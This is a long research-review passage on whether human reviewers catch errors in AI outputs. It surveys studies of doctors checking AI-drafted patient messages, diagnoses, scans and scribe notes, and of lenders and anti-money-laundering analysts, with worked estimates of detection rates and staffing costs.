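Biro and colleagues (2025), writing in *npj Digital Medicine*, gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four drafts contained serious faults, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

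- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's illness as a stomach bug when the symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports how well 20 doctors caught faults in AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages. The average doctor missed 66.6% of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Each fault was missed by at least 13 doctors. Five noticed the problem with the reply about a child.

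Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each fault, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the fault in.

Afterwards, 75% of the doctors judged the drafts safe to use and 90% said they trusted them. Their trust had some basis, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted fault. Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors miss errors partly because people pay less attention when most of what they check is sound. Dartmouth reports that editing a draft properly may take longer than writing the reply, which also gives doctors a reason to skim.

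Twenty doctors is a small sample. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true rate among similar doctors could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The study also had no group that answered the messages without drafts, so we don't know how many of these doctors would have missed the ketoacidosis anyway, or whether the drafts made them worse at answering patients.

### Flawed advice on a diagnosis

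Doctors might do better if they knew more about how AI fails. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to see the model's own suggestions and half to see a version with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

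| | Sound advice on all six cases | Flawed advice on three cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The raw difference is found by subtraction, while the adjusted difference comes from a statistical model meant to remove the influence of other factors. They are easy to confuse here because the adjusted difference in the reasoning score is almost the same as the raw difference in correct diagnoses. The adjusted difference in the score has a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points, which is clear evidence of harm but leaves its size uncertain.

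These figures probably understate the effect of a single bad suggestion, because both groups had sound advice on the other three cases. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, where the raw difference in correct diagnoses would be about 29 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

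Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these doctors from ChatGPT's errors. The training may still have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did because every participant had taken the course. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it doesn't establish whether partly flawed advice is worse than none. The team has since tested warning cues on 72 doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

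### Mammograms and brain scans

Radiology experiments show how much a reviewer's experience matters. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The readers believed that a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

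| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. But the table compares wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the gap could come from correct suggestions helping readers.

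In a later experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated those scans unremarkable 63% of the time without AI and 23% of the time with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

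Experience therefore protected readers fully in the aneurysm study but only partly in the mammogram study. Chance may explain some of the difference, as each aneurysm percentage comes from just 30 readings. The tasks also differ. A false mark on a scan shows the reader exactly where to look, and an expert may recognise a harmless variation in the artery. A wrong BI-RADS rating applies to the whole image and gives the reader nothing specific to check.

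*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes similar results in other specialties. Clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' performance overall but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. So a tool can reduce total errors and still cause some that the reader wouldn't have made alone.

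Clinicians sometimes change their answer after seeing the AI's for reasons other than automation bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents sometimes changed a mammogram rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. Greater trust in the AI was the main reason when they changed only how confident they felt. Researchers who see only the final answer can't tell which reason applied. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 breast-imaging simulation, counts automation bias whenever a resident's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This is easy to score, but it includes residents who would have made the same mistake unaided.

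### How far these results apply to daily practice

In experiments with planted errors, researchers know how many errors there were, so they can calculate a detection rate. Random assignment can also show that bad advice caused worse performance. It is much harder to estimate the detection rate in an ordinary clinic.

Faults were common in these experiments, affecting 22% of the drafts in the patient-message study, 30% of the last 40 mammogram suggestions, and half of the cases that one group saw in Pakistan. If serious faults are rarer in routine work, reviewers will see longer runs of sound drafts and may pay even less attention. Similarly, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they call an image abnormal when a reading list contains more cancers than usual.

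Other features of the experiments could make doctors look worse than they are. An invented patient can't come to harm, and the doctor has never met them. A family doctor who knows the child with ketoacidosis might recognise the danger sooner, or could phone the parents. But volunteers know they are being studied and don't have a full waiting room, which could make them perform better than usual. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger, so the two-thirds miss rate could be too high or too low for a typical clinic.

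The format of these studies also limits what they can show. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of diagnostic support from language models have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, in which the doctor isn't still questioning the patient. A 75-minute session can't show whether attention fades over months of use. The researchers also choose the errors, and the average in the patient-message study counts a misspelled medicine as much as a missed case of ketoacidosis.

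A hospital should therefore be wary of using the one-third detection rate in its own safety case. The experiments are more useful for comparing conditions, such as experienced versus inexperienced readers, than for predicting how many errors a particular clinic will miss.

### Errors in ambient-scribe notes

Studies in working clinics have the opposite problem. The patients and notes are real, but nobody knows how many errors there were to find. The University of California, Davis ran a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 volunteer doctors used an ambient scribe to create 7,545 notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked each doctor to rate 20 drafts from their own visits. Most rated fewer, and the error rates come from only 356 drafts:

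| Fault in the draft | Share of the 356 drafts |
|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have written | 18.0% |
| Invented something nobody had discussed | 11.5% |
| Wrongly included or misattributed something from the visit | 9.3% |
| Showed possible bias against a group of patients | 1.1% |

The doctors also scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Most errors were mild or moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained one that scored 4 or 5. One included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not part of the doctor's plan. Another listed diabetes for a patient who did not have it. If the rated drafts were typical, the scribe produced about 400 drafts with serious errors in two months.

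We can't tell from the pilot how many of those errors reached the medical record. The doctors who reviewed the drafts also decided what counted as an error, so any error they overlooked is missing from the figures. They also had a form that prompted them to look for each type of error, which they wouldn't have on a normal day. Taylor and colleagues recommend that future studies use several reviewers and compare the notes with transcripts of the visits.

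The vendor could supply editing data for only 960 individual notes. Doctors left 14.9% of these notes unedited, and the median note had 9% of its words changed. The doctors were not necessarily careless, since 68% of the rated drafts had no reported fault. The variation between doctors is more worrying. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Specialty explains some of this difference, because ear, nose and throat doctors edited far more than family doctors. Still, a hospital that wants to know whether anyone is signing unread notes should start by rechecking the work of those who edit least.

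*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compared hospital summaries drafted by AI with summaries drafted by doctors. Residents edited both kinds, and senior doctors then rated the results. Overall quality was equal, and the edited AI summaries were more complete, but they also contained slightly more false or distorted statements, by about one point on a ten-point scale. The residents had left these errors in, though most were minor.

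### Where "63.6% to 7.8%" comes from

In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, a 2018 study of dictation, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues found that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, but most of the improvement happened before the doctor reviewed the note. O'Kane and colleagues report these figures in a passage on AI-generated notes. The figures are not strong evidence that a doctor's sign-off makes ambient scribes safe.

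In 2016, doctors at two US health organisations dictated notes, and Nuance's Dragon Medical 360 | eScription software turned the speech into text. A professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. Zhou and colleagues took 217 of these notes, made their own careful transcripts from the recordings, and checked the text at each stage:

| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
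|---|---|---|
| Software's transcript | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist's edits | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor's review and signature | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 427 and the doctors by another 20. A clinic that uses an ambient scribe usually has no transcriptionist, so the doctor gets the unedited draft.

The doctors roughly halved the errors that reached them, but that isn't a good estimate of how they would do with a scribe. Those errors were probably harder to spot than a scribe's, because a professional had already missed them. On the other hand, a doctor who has dictated a note chose every word and knows what it should contain, which isn't true of a scribe's draft.

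The study supports the narrower claim that a person whose job is to correct text can remove most of the errors in a rough transcript. If anything, it supports having someone other than the busy doctor check a scribe's draft first.

### Why omissions are harder to notice

In one dictated note from the study by Zhou and colleagues, the doctor said that the patient should take oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. "Every four hours for pain" is a normal instruction, so the note showed no sign of missing words.

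A doctor can see and check a false statement in a note, such as an invented diagnosis of diabetes. But the doctor has to remember what should be in the note to notice an omission, such as the missing aspirin in the case of the woman with the painful knee.

Omissions are also more common. O'Kane and colleagues report invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes, and omissions of 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. However, 44% of the invented sentences could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. A 2026 study of summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found invented statements in 2 of 100 and omissions in 25, according to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*

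The claim that reviewers catch fewer omissions than false statements still rests more on reasoning than on measurement. The doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues caught about a quarter to a third of each, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The same paper cites a study in which clinicians found 50.4% of omissions when they had the source document beside the summary. In another, twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of the words missing from reports, though a missing word often leaves a sentence that reads oddly. The tasks differ too much for these rates to be compared.

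How well clinicians catch errors is hard to measure, partly because they disagree about what a note should include. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two doctors reviewed 250 possible omissions that software had found in 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one doctor considered 141 of these clinically meaningful, but both agreed on only 71. For the other 70, the doctors would disagree about whether a reviewer who left the omission uncorrected had made a mistake.

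*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions. When six doctors wrote notes on the same cases by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time, which suggests that many of the details were unimportant. The audit also found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. All but the least experienced of the six doctors deleted it.

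### When the software is more accurate than the reviewer

A doctor is usually the best judge of whether a note about their own patient matches what happened in the room, but not necessarily of whether software has recommended the right diagnosis. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was far more accurate than the doctors it was compared with.

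Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and the doctors each began with a short description of a patient, asked questions, ordered tests and then gave a diagnosis. The doctors could use reference materials. On 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time and generalist physicians 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency department cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%.

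UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* explains that the doctors worked alone and that the comparison left out the specialists and medical teams who usually handle such complex cases. Much of the accuracy came from the underlying language models, since GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the complex cases. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* adds that the emergency cases came only from patients who were admitted and had a clear final diagnosis. When a patient's file didn't contain the answer to a question, the simulation could make one up. The study measured whether diagnoses were correct but didn't measure whether patients got better.

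It would be wrong to conclude that MAI-DxO can replace a hospital's specialists. But on cases like these, a gap of 47 points is too wide to assume that a generalist who disagrees with the software is usually right. Suppose a doctor reviews the system's diagnoses for 100 cases of this kind, and the doctor's mistakes are independent of the system's:

| | Doctor's own diagnosis right | Doctor's own diagnosis wrong |
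|---|---|---|
| System right | 30 | 53 |
| System wrong | 6 | 11 |

Accepting every recommendation gives 83 correct diagnoses. A doctor who always follows their own judgement gets 36. A perfect reviewer, who overrides the system only in the six cases where the doctor is right and the system is wrong, gets 89. A more realistic reviewer might correct four of those six errors but also overrule ten of the system's correct diagnoses. That would give 77 correct diagnoses, six fewer than with no review.

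The formula for the residual error rate given earlier assumed that reviewers add no errors of their own. Without that assumption, if *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, then

residual error rate = *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is again the share of faulty outputs and *d* the detection rate. Review reduces errors only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. If the system is wrong 17% of the time and the reviewer corrects a third of its mistakes, the reviewer must spoil fewer than about 7% of the correct outputs. If a better system is wrong only 5% of the time, the limit falls to about 1.8%. The more accurate the software, the fewer wrong overrides it takes to cancel out the benefit of review.

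Doctors sometimes ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, some with a language model and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had access to it gained very little of its advantage.

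In Pakistan, by contrast, doctors relied too much on advice that was wrong. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of AI might have helped there, but it would probably have made the doctors in the 2024 trial use good advice even less. Doctors need a way to recognise which recommendations are wrong, which a general warning doesn't provide.

The arithmetic also treats every override as equally harmful. Ordering another blood test because the software's diagnosis seems doubtful may do little harm, but cancelling cancer treatment could be fatal. A doctor also has a much stronger reason to overrule the software after noticing something that isn't in the file, such as a patient struggling to get out of a chair, than after merely reading the same test results differently.

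Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. If the researchers also follow up on the cases where the two disagree, they could learn how often the doctor was right. A hospital needs to know this about its own doctors to tell whether frequent overrides are making its patients safer.

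## Do reviewers in finance catch errors and bias?

Researchers have tested reviewers in finance less often than they have tested clinicians, and mostly on loans. Loans are convenient to study because researchers can later check whether the borrower repaid. The experiments usually measure whether a person's involvement improves decisions overall, rather than the share of errors reviewers catch, which Biro and colleagues found to be one-third for doctors checking messages. Experiments with fraud analysts, such as *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), have mainly compared ways of explaining the software's score to them.

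In lending, reviewers can improve on the software's decisions when they have information about the borrower that the software lacks, but they also override good advice and add their own biases.

### Fair and discriminatory advice

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) asked 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to lend to or hire. Half worked in banking and half in human resources. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the study's design.

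The borrowers were real people who had played a game some months earlier. Each received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which an investment turned into 300. They could send back any amount of the 300, and returned 108 on average. Each banker then saw 12 pairs of these borrowers, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score, and picked one from each pair. The bankers' pay depended on what one of their chosen borrowers had sent back.

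About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants largely ignored both models. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one.

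Participants ignored most of the useful advice, but the AI still changed who they chose. Without AI, participants as a group favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic model, participants picked up some of the bias: men, at least, came to favour male candidates, and Italians did worse than without AI.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the JRC's full report, shows what this cost the bankers:

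| Advice the bankers saw | Average repayment from the borrowers they chose | Average repayment if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 points | |
| Fair model | 107.2 points | 114.9 points |
| Generic model | 109.8 points | 119.8 points |

Bankers who decided alone did no better than picking borrowers at random. The last column may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants.

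Interviews with 13 participants help explain why reviewers can accept discriminatory advice. The participants saw their job as representing their employer, and put its interests above their own view of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

A bank can't reliably learn how much its staff rely on the software by asking them. In the JRC's survey, participants' stated reliance was unrelated to how often they had followed the software's advice. Participants who used the discriminatory model also rated it as fair as the others rated theirs, despite the warning.

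The experiment is weaker evidence about lenders than its size suggests. The main results on discrimination combine bankers with recruiters, and bankers who decided alone showed no clear bias by gender or nationality. The bankers also knew only six facts about each borrower, all of which the generic model had too. A loan officer who has met the applicant might have a better reason to disagree with the model.

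### Lenders who knew their customers

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested lenders who had expertise and private information to draw on. They worked with Credit2B, a platform that gives companies selling goods on credit a credit score for each customer and a recommended amount of credit to offer. In December 2018, the researchers gave a random half of 428 suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended amount, and told them to use their expertise and private information. The other suppliers saw only the recommendation, although many could already depart from it to some extent. The experiment therefore tests the effect of added discretion and doesn't compare people with software.

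Over the next two months, overdue payments fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider. The whole improvement came from privately owned customers with no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no measurable difference for listed customers or for private ones with accounts.

When several suppliers were competing for the same customer, the slider made late payment worse, but orders also rose much more for suppliers who had it. The model predicted who would pay on time, while a supplier might accept some late payment to win a sale. An override that looks like an error by the model's measure can therefore be a sensible business decision.

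Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and the researchers did not preregister the customer groups they compared. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board. The result for customers with little public information is plausible, but it needs repeating with today's models, which can draw on far more data.

### Private information, bias and noise

A reviewer may override software for both good and bad reasons. Suppose software recommends a $10,000 credit limit for a bakery. The supplier knows the bakery has just won a hotel contract, which would justify $14,000. But the supplier also adds $3,000 out of goodwill, having grown up in the owner's town, and another $2,000 after misjudging the case at the end of a long day. The final limit of $19,000 is $5,000 too high, while the software's was $4,000 too low, so the override made the decision worse even though the supplier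 was right about the contract.

A reviewer's goodwill towards one kind of customer is a bias, because it favours them every time and customers from elsewhere lose out. Misjudgements a reviewer makes when tired are noise, since they might have gone the other way on another day. Noise can cancel out on average across a thousand customers, even though each of them still gets the wrong limit.

All three appear at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 loans that the company's 24 loan officers approved in 2024. The AI recommends whether to lend and on what terms. The company then assigns the case at random to an officer, who interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these approved loans.

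The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the company had followed the AI. But the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of loans. How much they added depended on the circumstances:

- When an officer's notes recorded that the borrower's family would support the business, the officer's contribution was higher by about half a percentage point of the amount lent.
- When the officer and the borrower came from the same place, it was about one point lower.
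- When the officer was behind colleagues on the number of loans approved, it was about 0.7 points lower.

Officers also added less at busy times and around public holidays, which the researchers attribute to mental fatigue. In July 2024 the company began judging officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, personal ties and pressure to approve loans did less harm, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more harm.

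Chen and colleagues' comparisons between circumstances are more convincing than their finding that officers outperformed the AI overall. To estimate what the AI would have earned, they assumed that borrowers would have defaulted just as often under its terms, even on loans it would have refused. The estimate therefore largely leaves out what the AI might have gained by identifying bad borrowers.

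In a randomised experiment on car loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. Human underwriters did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans, but worse on risky and complex ones.

This seems to contradict Costello and colleagues, who found that people helped most with the customers who were hardest to assess. But those customers were hard to assess because little information about them was public, so a supplier's own knowledge was more valuable. A complex car loan is hard to assess because there are many facts to weigh, which software does better. A lender that sends every "difficult" application to a person is probably including some that software would assess better.

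### Choosing when to disagree

Good reviewers rarely override the software. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) found in a field experiment on loan applications that evaluators and an algorithm working together made better decisions than either did alone. Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gain came from fairly few corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

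Evaluators who could see the algorithm's main reasons did not override it much more often, but they were better at choosing when to do so, particularly when its reasons contradicted each other. According to Lu, these corrections mainly prevented good applicants from being refused, without adding many risky approvals. *1 + 1 > 2?*, by Lu and Zhang, reports a similar result from an Asian microloan company, where evaluators became more accurate and showed less gender bias when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations.

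Explanations alone may not be enough. The JRC's participants also saw how the AI had graded each characteristic, but did no better than those without AI. They had almost no other information to check the grades against.

Overrides can also hurt the applicants that review is supposed to protect. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a system that warns the lender when a prediction is uncertain. A lender who sees the warning might reject an applicant the model would have accepted. If lenders do this more often to minority applicants, that group ends up worse off than if the model had decided alone.

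A person's approval can also change what the customer does. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a large European savings bank in which a banker had the final say over AI-generated investment advice. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, and it made customers more likely to follow it, especially when the decision was riskier. Customers were better off as a result in this experiment, but following the advice would have cost them money if it had been bad.

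### Money-laundering alerts

Much of the recent data on AI in money-laundering review comes from companies that sell or use it. The vendor causaLens reports in *98% to 1%* that its system missed no genuine matches in a test on 300 customers. That result means little without the number of genuine matches in the test. If there were ten, a system that typically misses a quarter of genuine matches would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching them all. Another vendor, WorkFusion, says its software cuts the time spent reviewing negative news about customers by 80–90%, according to RegTech Analyst's *How AI agents are cutting costs in AML operations*. That figure doesn't measure what the reviewers missed.

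Staff at the Singapore bank OCBC reported results from live use of software that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Detection, Attribution, Narration*). One model scores customers, and a language model writes an explanation of each score for the analyst. Under the bank's old rules, analysts confirmed 61% of 211 alerts a month. With the new system, they confirmed 89% of 302. By those figures, confirmed cases rose from about 129 to 269 a month, while false alerts fell from about 82 to 33.

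This is promising, but the analysts who confirmed the cases could see the software's explanations. If a fluent explanation made them more willing to confirm a case, the rate would have risen even if the alerts were no better. The bank also trains the model on their verdicts, so a customer they wrongly confirm as a mule can lead it to flag similar people. Police seizure orders, which the bank also uses as training data, are a more independent check.

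Academic tests avoid the commercial interest but usually lack real cases. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) require a language model to cite the evidence for and against its recommendation on each money-laundering alert. They change a few facts to see whether the recommendation changes sensibly. They used public and simulated data, so their results can't show how a tired analyst would use the model's recommendations.

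Most of the evidence on AI-drafted suspicious activity reports is about the drafts rather than the people checking them. The general-purpose models that Naik and colleagues tested handled simple cases reasonably well but became unreliable when there were several suspects or overlapping crimes. Investigators also have the most records to check in those cases.

### Crimes that nobody confirms

A bank can't calculate its reviewers' detection rate without knowing how many crimes they missed, and it seldom finds out. Cardholders complain when they spot a strange payment, but money laundering has no direct victim to report it, as *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) points out, and banks get little feedback on the reports they file. Even when a reported case ends in a conviction, the bank rarely learns of it promptly, if at all, according to *AMLgentex* (2025).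 Banks get even less feedback on alerts their analysts close, since the authorities usually never hear of them.

Consider a bank whose analysts review 1,000 alerts, report 60 and close 940. Even if all 60 reports are correct, the detection rate could be almost anything:

| Laundering cases among the closed alerts | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 92% |
| 60 | 50% |
| 540 | 10% |

The bank's records look the same in all three cases. Rechecking a random sample of closed alerts helps, but if there are only five missed cases, a sample of 200 will contain about one of them. The analyst who rechecks an alert also works from the same file as the first analyst and may make the same mistake.

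Crimes that never trigger an alert are even harder for reviewers to see. OCBC's model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but analysts can investigate about 100.

Researchers who simulate reviewers' work have to assume the figures they lack. In the simulated payments of *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), only 14.5% of criminal payments ever receive a confirmed label, and the more evasive schemes are confirmed at about half the usual rate. A bank that judged its analysts by confirmed cases would mostly measure how well they catch the easier crimes. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, analysts stop 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of scams in which criminals trick the victim into paying, and the documentation labels both figures as assumptions.

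Lending has a milder version of the same problem, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. Chinese privacy law bars the company that Chen and colleagues studied from keeping information on refused applications. Lenders therefore learn about their bad approvals but rarely about their wrongful refusals, which cause much of the harm from discrimination.

A bank can check whether a draft report matches the case file much more easily than it can establish whether the customer is a criminal. It could therefore plant false statements in some drafts to measure how often reviewers catch them, though this would not measure how often they catch money laundering.

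## How much staff time does review take?

How many errors reviewers catch depends partly on how long they spend on each output, and their time costs money. An organisation can estimate how many reviewers it needs from three numbers:

reviewers needed = outputs per day × minutes per output ÷ review minutes available per person per day

The minutes per output should include both reading and correcting the draft. Reviewers have less than the full working day available for review because they also take breaks, go to meetings and answer colleagues' questions. If reviewers add no errors, the residual error rate is the error rate before review × (1 − detection rate).

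Suppose a health system's software drafts 2,000 messages to patients a day, of which 5% are faulty, and each reviewer has 360 minutes a day for review. All the figures in this example are assumptions, including the detection rates:

| | Two minutes per draft | 30 seconds per draft |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per day | 4,000 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| Reviewers needed | about 11 | about 3 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 30% |
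| Faulty drafts caught | 60 | 30 |
| Faulty drafts sent | 40 | 70 |
| Residual error rate | 2% | 3.5% |

Faster review frees about eight people and lets through 30 more faulty messages a day. Managers can see the salary savings in the budget, but they will learn about the extra faulty messages only if someone rechecks the reviewers' work. A detection rate of 30% is plausible, since the doctors Biro and colleagues tested caught about a third of the planted faults.

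Slower review takes 3,000 more minutes a day than faster review and catches 30 more faults, so each extra fault caught takes 100 minutes of staff time. If the vendor improves the software until only 1% of drafts are faulty, and detection rates stay the same, slower review catches 12 of the 20 faulty drafts and faster review catches six. Each extra fault caught then takes 500 minutes. Better software therefore makes slower review look less worthwhile, and managers will be tempted to cut it. Whether 500 minutes is too much depends on how serious the fault is, which could range from a misspelled street name to a missed blood clot.

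If each reviewer works 220 of the year's 250 working days, the health system has to employ about 13 to have 11 at work every day. The number of messages also varies from day to day. If 2,600 come in on a Monday, 11 reviewers have about 90 seconds for each message, so they may catch the smallest share of errors on the busiest day.

### When a draft saves time

An AI draft saves time only if reviewing and editing it takes less time than writing without it. A good draft may easily pass that test, but reviewers also spend time reading drafts that they then throw away. Let *u* be the time it takes to write a reply unaided, *r* the time to read and check a draft, *c* the time to correct a usable draft, and *p* the share of drafts that are usable. A reviewer who reads every draft, and starts again when it is no good, spends an average of *r* + *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *u* on each reply. That is less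 than *u* only if

*r* < *p* × (*u* − *c*)

Suppose a reply takes 150 seconds to write unaided and a usable draft takes 30 seconds to correct. If half the drafts are usable, the reviewer must read and check each draft, usable or not, in under 60 seconds to save time overall. If only a fifth are usable, the limit is 24 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read a long draft, let alone open the patient's record.

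Clinicians in the early pilots used few of the AI drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 studies, including several in which clinicians answered real patients. At Stanford, 162 clinicians used a draft for an average of 20% of their replies, and spent as long reading messages and writing replies as they had before. The 73 who answered surveys still reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. Starting from a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch, but the pilot had no comparison group to rule out other explanations.

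The San Diego study did have a comparison group. Researchers examined 10,679 replies to patients from primary care doctors, some of whom had access to AI drafts. Doctors with access spent significantly more time reading, no less time replying, and sent longer replies. The extra reading makes sense because they had to read the draft as well as the patient's message. In the researchers' examples, doctors kept the draft's pleasantries, which take the least thought to write, but made substantive changes to the rest.

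Other health systems had similar difficulties. In one, clinicians used 12% of the drafts. In another, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% after nurses joined the pilot, but clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. With the writing and correction times assumed above, clinicians would have about 14 seconds to read and check each draft if 12% were usable, and about 43 seconds if 35.8% were.

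Most of the evidence for time savings comes from people's own estimates. Retina specialists answering made-up questions reported being quicker with an AI draft, and radiation oncologists answering hypothetical patients reported being more efficient. Even in the health system where clinicians used 12% of the drafts, more than 90% of nurses believed the tool made them more efficient. People may judge how long a task took partly by how hard it felt, so a hospital that surveys its staff after a pilot could report a saving that its computer logs don't show.

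These pilots used GPT-4. Newer models should produce more usable drafts, but the reviewer still has to read them.

### How much editing newer drafts need

The Dartmouth analysis used more recent models, but it estimated how much clinicians would edit and did not time them. Seegmiller and colleagues set aside about 144,000 of the 146,000 conversations for training and compared the models on test sets of 100 to 300 messages.

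A separate language model compared each draft with a clinician's own reply, sentence by sentence. Content found only in the clinician's reply counted as text the clinician would have to add, and content found only in the draft counted as text to delete. The team used these additions and deletions to estimate how much work the clinician would save by editing the draft.

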